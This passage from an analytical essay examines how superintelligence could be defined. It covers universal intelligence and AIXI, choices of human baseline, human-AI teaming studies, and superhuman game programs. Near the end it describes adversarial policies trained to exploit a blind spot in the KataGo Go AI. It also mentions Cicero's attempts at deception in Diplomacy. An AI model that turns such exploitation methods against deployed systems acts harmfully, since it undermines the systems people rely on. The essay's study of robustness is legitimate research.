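The same weights make Υ a poor guide to what a system could do in the world. A realistic chemistry laboratory takes a very long program to describe, so its weight is tiny. An agent could go from useless to brilliant at running the laboratory with little change in its score, unless the improvement also helped it in simpler environments.

### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about the world it is in, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it uses Bayes's rule to shift weight towards the environments that made the observation more likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the interaction. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because useful information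 raises the reward it can expect later.

AIXI gets the maximum Υ almost by construction. The formula uses AIXI's own starting weights, so Υ is the reward AIXI expects before it begins, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that expected reward. It is optimal on average, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI*.

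Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K(μ) in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces something, one has to know which of the shorter candidates would eventually produce it and which would run for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case. Approximations exist and in principle improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

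*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, places AIXI at the end of a continuum that runs from today's systems through AGI and ASI. Its task-based definition of an ASI is a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Such a system would still be far less capable than AIXI. The continuum gives Genewein and colleagues a formal reason to think that the human level is not the top of the scale.

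The universal intelligence measure, Υ, gives less support to the strong sense of "superintelligence". Υ can't exceed 1, so if scores keep rising, the gains must eventually shrink. The formula also doesn't include self-improvement. AIXI learns about its environment, but in the original theory it isn't part of any environment it considers, so it can't represent a change to its own machinery. Genewein and colleagues list this as a shortcoming and point to recent work that places the agent inside its world. An argument for open-ended growth would have to rest on that newer theory or on evidence from real systems, because a theoretical maximum doesn't show how fast anything will approach it.

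### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can simulate any other after loading a fixed interpreter, so an object's complexity can differ between two machines by at most a constant number of bits. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless because this constant is negligible for a long file. In Υ, however, the constant appears in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

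The three games show how easily this can reverse a ranking. If a second reference machine needs four bits for game 1 and two for game 2, with game 3 unchanged, P scores 0.11 and Q scores 0.26, even though the agents themselves are the same.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. For example, someone could build a reference machine whose shortest programs describe worlds that behave normally while the agent is idle but permanently withhold all reward once it acts. An AIXI based on this machine starts out almost certain that acting will end all reward. As long as idleness earns a little reward, it stays idle and never collects the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter proved that any computable agent, however foolish, comes close to the maximum score on some reference machine. They concluded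 that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

A defender could answer, seemingly rightly, that nobody would choose such a perverse machine in good faith. But there is no generally accepted criterion for a natural machine, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice. Choosing the machine means choosing the weights, which is the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor raised about putting a bat and a lawyer on one scale. An agent can't avoid this difficulty by being ahead in every environment, because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and another rewards the second's.

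Some philosophers object to the sum itself. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that all systems share to some degree, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities with no common measure. They point out that the formula presupposes the realist view, since adding up results from different environments makes sense only if the results are comparable. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the directions and distances they have travelled. This works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks matter more. A realist replies that ants and people are both solving the problem of planning a path, with different equipment. A pluralist thinks the observer has imposed that common problem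 on two quite different animals.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism, which is that the word "intelligent" hardly distinguishes anything if it applies to every strategy that suits its surroundings. The dispute is less damaging for superintelligence than it looks, though, because a pluralist can still accept a definition that requires superiority on each task separately.

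### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

This old question became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. As an example, he said people are terrible at chess because they can't hold a large tree of possible moves in memory.

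Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepted the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it has to learn. But he held that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines. In response to the chess example, he said that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is remarkable that creatures with brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all.

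Hassabis and LeCun can both be right, as a small calculation shows. A rule that assigns a yes or no to every combination of twenty yes-or-no inputs is a table with about a million entries. A patient person with enough paper could copy out any such table and apply it correctly, so in this sense people can handle any of them, as Hassabis claims. But the number of possible tables has more than 300,000 digits, and nearly all the tables lack any pattern, so nobody could fill in their missing entries from a sample. People can quickly learn only the tiny share whose structure suits them, as LeCun claims.

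Hassabis's sense of "general" is of little use for defining superintelligence. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1985 can compute whatever a modern data centre can. If humans are already general in this sense, no machine can be more general than they are. A superintelligence would have to be faster or more accurate than humans, or need less data, and these advantages depend on the task.

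LeCun denies that intelligence is general without denying that machines could be superhuman. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview, he said he had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and repeated in the same answer that human intelligence is "not general at all". His doubts about the danger rest instead on an argument he made on the podcast, that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

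### The case for specialists

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side into a proposal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal. They say a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the usual ones fail. They argue that definitions modeled on human generality are inconsistent, because humans aren't general, and that definitions covering everything computable aren't feasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem and naming Legg and Hutter.

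The theorem doesn't support that last charge, because it concerns a uniform average, which Legg and Hutter don't use. Their measure is also a scale, so an agent can have a score on it without being good at everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited energy. A system that spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to a system that concentrates on a few. This argument is separate from the theorem, which would hold even with unlimited energy, and it assumes that work on one task does little for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that shared structure is common, but they don't establish how much any particular pair of tasks would benefit.

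Their favourite example is protein folding. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it was designed and trained for that one problem. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would beat the specialist at either. Even if they are right, the combined system could still do both better than any human. Their argument compares generalist machines with specialist ones, but a definition of superintelligence compares machines with people, so a generalist can do worse than the specialists at every task and still meet the definition.

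Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match a narrow one if it specialises internally, for instance by sending each query to the part of the network that handles it best. A task-based definition does not restrict internal design, so a thousand narrow programs connected by a good router would qualify as superintelligent if together they beat people at the listed tasks.

The replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is close to what they reject. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure of success is how fast it learns. This is an improvement in one respect, because speed of learning is a single quantity, whereas nobody can keep testing an ever longer list of finished skills. But evaluators still have to choose the new tasks on which to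 measure it, and that choice does much to determine whether a system qualifies. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks by requiring "utility", but they leave utility undefined and call the exact definition largely irrelevant to their case.

### Generality relative to a distribution

Majumdar argues that the claim "this system is an AGI" is undefined unless it specifies four things: the family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, how performance is scored, and the budget of time, computing power and other resources.

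Whether a system passes can depend on how probable each task is. A system that does well on one task and badly on another passes if the first is certain to come up and fails if the second is. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but claims about AGI regularly leave the probabilities out.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can destroy a system's generality, by mixing in a task that the system fails. This claim is too strong. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and the system fails on 1 percent. To push it over the limit, someone has to move at least 4 percent of the total probability onto tasks it fails. A very small change can therefore disqualify only a system that barely passes.

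Another of Majumdar's theorems, "No Distribution-Independent AGI", states that for a finite family of tasks, a system's lowest possible average score, across all ways of assigning probabilities to the tasks, equals its score on its worst task. A system that meets the required standard even on its worst task therefore meets it on average under any probabilities, just as System B kept its lead under any weights. This helps defenders of "superintelligence" more than the theorem's title suggests, although Majumdar infers from it that every claim of generality needs a stated distribution.

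Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case, and that the idea of an AI system that relies on certifying its own generality to improve itself is therefore confused. Such results concern a single method that must give the right answer for every possible program. They don't prevent developers, or an AI system, from testing a particular successor and accepting good statistical evidence that it is better.

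### What a restricted set of tasks gives up

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to make sense of what happens as the class of relevant tasks grows, rather than applying it literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the class to tasks of "current and future human interest". The limit could be hard, excluding all other tasks, or soft, making them less probable.

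They warn that a hard limit would invalidate many of the guarantees that theorists have proved for AIXI. On a fixed set of benchmarks, a specialised algorithm such as a large neural network may beat AIXI, which is certain to overtake it only once the set is broad enough. Getting better at what people care about is therefore different from getting closer to AIXI. If people cared only about game 3 in the example, Q would be perfect and P worthless, even though P has the higher Υ on the first reference machine.

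Someone could equivocate here by citing results on human tasks to show that AI is approaching universal intelligence, then concluding that it will eventually overcome any obstacle people put in its way. The evidence covers only a restricted set of tasks, so it doesn't support a conclusion about all tasks. Genewein and colleagues don't make this mistake. They insist that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list limits such as the speed of light, experiments that can't run faster than real time, and problems that no algorithm can decide.

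The words "and future" extend their suggestion beyond people's current interests, which examiners can list, to interests that nobody can list yet. A claim that covers future interests therefore has to assume that skill at the listed tasks carries over to tasks outside the list. Testers can gather evidence for this by withholding some tasks from the developers until the system is finished, though they can only withhold tasks that somebody has already thought of.

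Giving up unlimited generality does little harm to the argument for catastrophe, because no computable system could be that general. Humans are very bad at nearly all computable functions, yet they dominate the planet. A system that far surpassed them at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning would be worrying even if it had equally large weaknesses elsewhere. But if "general" covers only a restricted set of tasks, nobody can infer these abilities from the word, so a definition has to list them.

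## Which humans a system must beat

A task-based definition must also specify which people the system has to beat. Majumdar considers "human" an ill-defined opponent because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. People do differ in these ways, but this only counts against using "human" without saying which humans and under what conditions. An examiner could test a machine against "licensed accountants, working alone with a spreadsheet for one day", although that is also a sociological comparison.

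### From the median person to humans with AI

The median person is the weakest baseline in common use. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be well above the median on many of these tasks because current models already are. The median is a very low standard for skills that few people learn, such as reading a chest X-ray, which the median person can't do at all.

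Definitions of superintelligence more often use the best expert as the standard. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. No laureate is outstanding in all of these, so the system is compared with a different person in each field. A system that meets this standard is ahead of any one person, but the standard doesn't compare it with a biologist, a programmer and an engineer working together.

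The next baseline is an expert who can use software. If experts are compared without their ordinary tools, very old machines can count as superhuman. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies faster than any mathematician can mentally, yet nobody calls it superintelligent, partly because mathematicians can use calculators too.

Teams with tools and, at a larger scale, organisations can divide the work and have members check each other's results, but they don't outperform individuals at every task. Ten thousand people voting on each move would probably play worse chess than the world champion. Genewein and colleagues therefore use as their standard the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve on each task, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size.

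The most demanding baseline is humans assisted by AI, possibly by the very system they are competing against.

A hypothetical forecasting contest shows how much the choice of human competitors matters. Several competitors give probabilities for a few hundred political events. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A competitor's final score is the average across all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. The AI scores 0.14.

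| Human baseline | Error | The AI's error by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecaster | 0.20 | 30% lower |
| Best individual | 0.15 | 7% lower |
| Team with tools | 0.12 | 17% higher |

The AI is superhuman if the baseline is the median forecaster or the best individual, but not if it is the team. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to systems that outperform "all humans", which could include or exclude this AI, because it beats every individual human but loses to a few of them working together.

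Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting can also be read in more than one way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates it as the claim that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, "particularly" teams and "especially" people with simple automated tools. On the invented figures, the prediction holds when AI is compared with the team, but whether it holds for the best individual depends on whether a lead of 0.01 is meaningful.

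The right human baseline depends on the question. An employer who wants to replace one forecaster needs to compare the AI with that forecaster, while a government worried about being outplanned needs to compare it with a whole intelligence service. If someone cites an AI's victory over individuals as evidence that it could outplan governments, "humans" means individuals in the premise and governments in the conclusion, even if the meaning of "superintelligence" stays the same.

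### Tools on the human side

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the human baseline should include tools such as AI, because biology doesn't fix what humans can do. Responding to Scott Alexander, they use the example of a time traveller from the savanna asked to predict elections. The traveller would have much the same brain as a modern forecaster, but no polls, no records of past elections and no theory of probability. They also argue that even the lowest error a forecaster could reach falls when polling improves or forecasters train better. Some of that training may come from research done with AI, so an advance in AI can improve the human baseline as well as the system being compared with it.

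They also think that a trained team with basic software can forecast about as well as the data allow, because the calculations, unlike those in chess, are fairly simple. This is a separate claim about one task, since someone could let the humans use tools and still expect an AI to find patterns that the team had missed.

The general argument for including tools seems right. Writing and arithmetic are tools, and a baseline that excluded them would describe nobody who does cognitive work today. But if the tools include the AI under test, people can copy its answers. If a new model brings the forecasting error down to 0.05, a team that would score 0.12 without it can score 0.05 too. They would still tie if the model reached 0.01, so the comparison can't measure what the AI contributes.

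Two other comparisons would show what the AI and the people each contribute. The AI's contribution is the difference between the team's performance with and without it, which is 0.07 here. Comparing the AI's performance alongside people with its performance alone gives the people's contribution, which is zero. Humans with AI are as good as AI in this case, but only because the humans have stopped doing anything.

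The tie also doesn't show who is making the decisions. A minister who signs whatever his adviser drafts will produce documents exactly as good as the adviser's, but he is in charge only if he can recognise a bad draft or dismiss the adviser. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of capable systems, and equal scores don't show that they would, because people might match an AI on every test by copying answers they can't check.

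Medical trials suggest a fairer rule. Patients in the control group may receive the best existing treatment, but not the drug under test. Likewise, the human side could use every tool except the system being tested. But those tools would include last year's AI model, so the test could miss progress that builds up over many years. Suppose each year's model has an error 10 percent lower than that of people using the previous year's model. No model ever beats its opponents by much, so none "far exceeds" humans, yet after ten years the error has fallen by about two thirds. To measure that change, the people who set the baseline have to limit the human side to tools available at a fixed date.

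### Google DeepMind's 2010 baseline

Genewein and colleagues fix such a date in *From AGI to ASI*. They recognise that better technology and education make humans more capable, so the level of human performance keeps changing. In the extreme case, humans could always match ASI on any task by first inventing ASI and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues reject this as clearly against the spirit of the term.

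They therefore set a minimum standard for ASI. The system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group with these features:

- it consists of tens of thousands of expert-level people who coordinate well;
- it works for ten years on a single problem;
- it has the technology, textbooks and other cultural products that were available in 2010.

The system must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A group of 20,000 people working for ten years would put in 200,000 person-years, and the system would have to do better within about a year. Genewein and colleagues compare a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They judge that such a group could not win by building ASI first.

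The human group can still use AI despite the 2010 date, because it may build new tools during its ten years. Real researchers started from 2010 technology and by 2016 had built AlphaGo, which beat a world-class Go professional. A group that had to play Go could presumably do the same, and an ASI would then have to beat something like AlphaGo. The rule stops the regress at the point where the humans' tool would itself be an ASI, which is all the regress argument requires.

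Nobody can run this contest as described, because no examiner can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010. A substitute would be to test a system on problems that a large field worked on for a decade without solving. Problems that researchers solved between 2010 and 2020 would make a weaker test, because current models have been trained on the solutions. If a system solved one of the unsolved problems within a year, without relying on recent discoveries that the field had lacked, that would be good evidence that it had met the standard on that problem. But the definition covers virtually all tasks, so an examiner would need many such results from very different fields.

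This standard is far above the level of the median person. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only matched experts in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it falls between their definitions of AGI and ASI. By Bostrom's 1998 definition, a system much smarter than the best individual brains would qualify even if a large laboratory could still outperform it. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same systems in 2030 and disagree about whether superintelligence will have arrived.

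Genewein and colleagues also considered and rejected what they call a "human obsolescence" definition, which would count a system as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. They think this sets a higher standard, potentially much higher, because people using AI might reach well into the superhuman range themselves. They also worry that the definition invites a misunderstanding, because even if people could add no cognitive work to what a system does, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

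The rejected definition has another weakness. People may add nothing to a system because it already does everything they could do, or because they work badly with it. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases, and experiments suggest that the second is common.

### What people add to an AI

Chess players were early to team up with computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess" against Veselin Topalov, in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but the advanced match ended 3–3, apparently because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters using engines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their machines.

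At that time, people could still see things that chess programs missed. The programs have since become far stronger, which leaves a human partner much less to correct. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, almost every game now ends in a draw. So many draws make it hard to show whether a human adds anything.

Experiments on other tasks allow a more direct comparison. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured humans alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

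Human-AI combinations beat humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from cases where the AI alone outperformed the humans alone (*g* = −0.54). Where the humans did better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. In both tasks, the AI was right 73 percent of the time.

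| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, and that people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong places. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps.

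Nothing in the arithmetic forces a weaker human to make a stronger AI worse. In the invented contest, the best individual scores 0.15 and the AI 0.14. If an examiner simply averages their two probabilities for every event, the resulting error is

(0.15 + 0.14)/2 − *D*/4,

where *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the two always differ by 25 percentage points, *D* is 0.0625 and the averaged forecast scores about 0.13, better than either alone. The human helps here by making different mistakes, without knowing when the AI is wrong. If the two always agree, *D* is zero and averaging gains nothing.

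People may also need a chance to learn what the AI is good at. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that participants in most of the experiments weren't told whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants did get this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the reanalysis can't establish that feedback caused the improvement.

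Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older, narrower kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 preprint covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also included a score for the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

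In the newer analysis, human-AI combinations beat humans by a wide margin when the AI was the better of the two, but not when the humans were. The 2024 analysis found its gain of 0.46 in the cases where humans were better, so that gain may not carry over to generative AI. Results were better when humans and AI divided the work, as Vaccaro and colleagues had suspected in 2024, though this too is a correlation across experiments.

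The size of these effects is uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and agents may have misread others. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular team's results. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, it provides little evidence about the newest models.

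Even so, two largely separate bodies of evidence count against the assumption that people with an AI will do at least as well as the AI because they can copy its answers. In these experiments, people often didn't copy the answers and did worse than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI isn't usefully more intelligent than people who have AI therefore depends on how well people use it. The experiments don't refute the claim for expert teams, which have more practice and more at stake than most study participants. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants did.

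### OpenAI's baseline

An OpenAI policy paper on taxes, working hours and other economic reforms, published on 6 April 2026, defines superintelligence as AI systems that can outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026), Fortune's report on the paper, omits the quoted words, which lowers the baseline from the smartest humans with AI to the smartest humans alone. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, uses "superintelligence" without defining it.

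The phrase "assisted by AI" leaves open which AI the humans may use. If they may use the same system, it can outperform them only when their involvement makes its results worse. This happened with the program that spotted fake hotel reviews, whose accuracy was 73 percent alone and 69 percent with human help, although the humans were study participants and not the smartest humans. On this reading, a system could start to meet the definition because people had become worse at working with it. If the humans may use only earlier systems, a new model has to beat experts using its predecessors, so the standard rises with every release.

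## What systems that already beat humans show

The human baseline in board games is hard to dispute because machines play against the best players in the world, both sides follow the same rules, and the results are public. Machines have won such contests for almost thirty years, which is long enough to check what beating humans does and doesn't imply.

### Chess and the size of a lead

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The match showed that a machine could beat the best human player, but the margin was narrow, and Kasparov had won 4–2 the year before.

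AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind tested it against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, because humans no longer offered a useful test. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that machines win at chess because the game rewards fast calculation. Calculation helps against people, who examine far fewer positions than either program, but AlphaZero beat Stockfish by judging positions better.

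Stockfish's developers have since added neural networks to the engine. They describe Stockfish 18 as stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers, and they say Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18.

Elo points are the usual measure of a lead in chess. The scale turns a difference between two ratings into an expected score per game, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation, gives a formula that closely matches its official tables. For the weaker player it comes to

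E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the rating gap. With no gap, E is 0.5. Suppose that a champion rated 2,800 plays a program rated 3,550. D is then 750, and 750/400 is 1.875. Ten to the power of 1.875 is about 75, so E is 1/76, or about 0.013. In 100 games the champion could expect 1.3 points, which might mean two or three draws and no wins. (The program's rating is invented. Engines mostly play each other, so their ratings don't transfer cleanly to the human scale.)

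Elo is a simpler way to define "far exceeds" than the AI Futures Project's standard deviations, because it needs only the results of contests. It could also work outside games, wherever a judge can compare two pieces of work without knowing who made them. But it can't measure the gap when one side wins every game. FIDE (2023) calls that gap "necessarily indeterminate" and sets it at 800 points by convention. Elo also measures how often a player wins, not by how much, so a sprinter who always beats her rival by a hundredth of a second would have an unlimited lead in Elo points.

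### Go and the handicap

AlphaGo, also from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and Ke Jie lost 0–3 to an AI the following year. The first version of AlphaGo studied human games before it played against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

Go players can also measure a lead by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because he thought humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would favour him. He lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and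 11.5 points.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought Shin would do well to win even once, and that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. The time limits favoured him. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin also observed that when KataGo was behind, it didn't take the desperate risks a human might. Three games under these conditions give only a rough estimate, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

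Still, the match shows that the size of a lead depends heavily on the unit. By Shin's account, the best human would expect to lose every even game, so the gap in Elo points would be enormous. Measured in points, the handicap that made the match close was about 5 percent of the board's 361 intersections. A small but reliable lead is enough in a winner-take-all contest. If a machine were 5 percent better at designing batteries, people would find it useful and perhaps not very frightening.

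The human baseline also rose. Park Jung-sang, a professional player who commentated on the match, said that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if players hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better machines also make people better, although in Go they haven't made people good enough to win an even game.

### Poker and Diplomacy

Poker players can't see each other's cards, whereas chess and Go players can see the whole board. With more than two players, even a theoretically balanced poker strategy isn't generally guaranteed to avoid losing. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2019, computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single server by playing against copies of itself. It then played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each against five professionals. After a statistical correction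 that removed much of the luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand. The standard error was 25, so the average was about 1.9 standard errors above zero. This is decent evidence that Pluribus was better than strong professionals, but much weaker evidence of how much better.

Diplomacy is a harder case. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, then move their armies at the same time. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, combined a planning program with a language model that wrote its messages. It played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, scored more than twice their average, and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game. The league's players varied in skill, and Cicero was not tested against the best in the world, so the results show that it was a strong player but not that it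 was superhuman.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents through strategy but struggled to deceive and persuade them. Negotiation is much of what distinguishes Diplomacy from chess, so a high overall score can hide a weakness in the skill that matters most to a particular argument. For example, Cicero's results are weak evidence that AI could talk generals into a coup, because its wins came from how it moved its armies.

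### Protein structure

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with the laboratory result. Scientists commonly treat a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental accuracy.

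Nobody can look at a chain of several hundred amino acids and say accurately how it will fold, so beating unaided humans at this task would prove very little. AlphaFold was instead compared with laboratory experiments, which humans carry out with equipment. It was about as accurate as good laboratories on many proteins and less accurate on others. It was also much faster and cheaper, since an experiment can take months or years and a prediction takes minutes or hours. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaFold superhuman in a single domain. That is fair if speed and cost count, but Bostrom's definition leaves open whether they do, so it doesn't settle whether AlphaFold qualifies.

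DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later published structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers still need laboratories to check the doubtful predictions and to find out how proteins move and how drugs affect them.

### What made these results possible

The games have clear rules, so a computer can determine who won. It can also simulate a whole game within seconds or minutes, using little computing power. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and correct its play after each batch. Only a few human activities can be practiced this way.

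| Task | Can a computer score an attempt? | How soon is the result known? | Where can practice come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go, poker | yes | seconds or minutes | self-play |
| Formal mathematical proof | yes, with a proof checker | seconds to hours | generated problems |
| Programming with good tests | mostly | minutes | generated programs |
| Protein structure | only against a measured structure | months or years for a new one | decades of laboratory records |
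| Diplomacy | the outcome, but not each promise | hours | self-play for moves, people for negotiation |
| Driving | partly, in simulation | seconds, though serious errors are rare | simulation and real roads |
| Economic policy | no | years | history and a few experiments |

AlphaFold is the exception, because its feedback came from slow, expensive experiments. But scientists had already done those experiments, and the system learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive. A machine can therefore still do well in a field with no simulator if people have kept good records for long enough.

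Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most important tasks are unlike games, using driving as an example in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes. Self-driving cars, like AlphaZero, improve in a loop. Better software lets them drive in harder conditions, which yields better data, which improves the software. But AlphaZero took hours to improve this way, while cars took more than two decades because every step had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits where learning requires experiments on people, as with drugs or economic policy.

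The Project replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, the long delay comes from machines needing too much data, and future systems could need less. The reply shows that the delay need not last two decades, but it leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has spent watching objects move before the first lesson. It also helps less with drug trials, because better use of data can reduce the number of trials, but even a perfect learner has to wait to see whether the patients in each one recover.

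### How a superhuman program loses

KataGo beats every human in an even game of normal Go, but it has lost most of its games against a program that amateurs can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and they used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It won by getting KataGo to let a large ring-shaped group of its stones be captured, a danger that a novice can learn to avoid. Human experts then learned the trick and used it to beat several strong programs without a computer's help.

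No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo ranks players in a single order and they form a cycle. A 97 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the attacker should be rated about 600 points above KataGo. The amateurs who beat the attacker should be rated higher still, yet KataGo would easily beat those amateurs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

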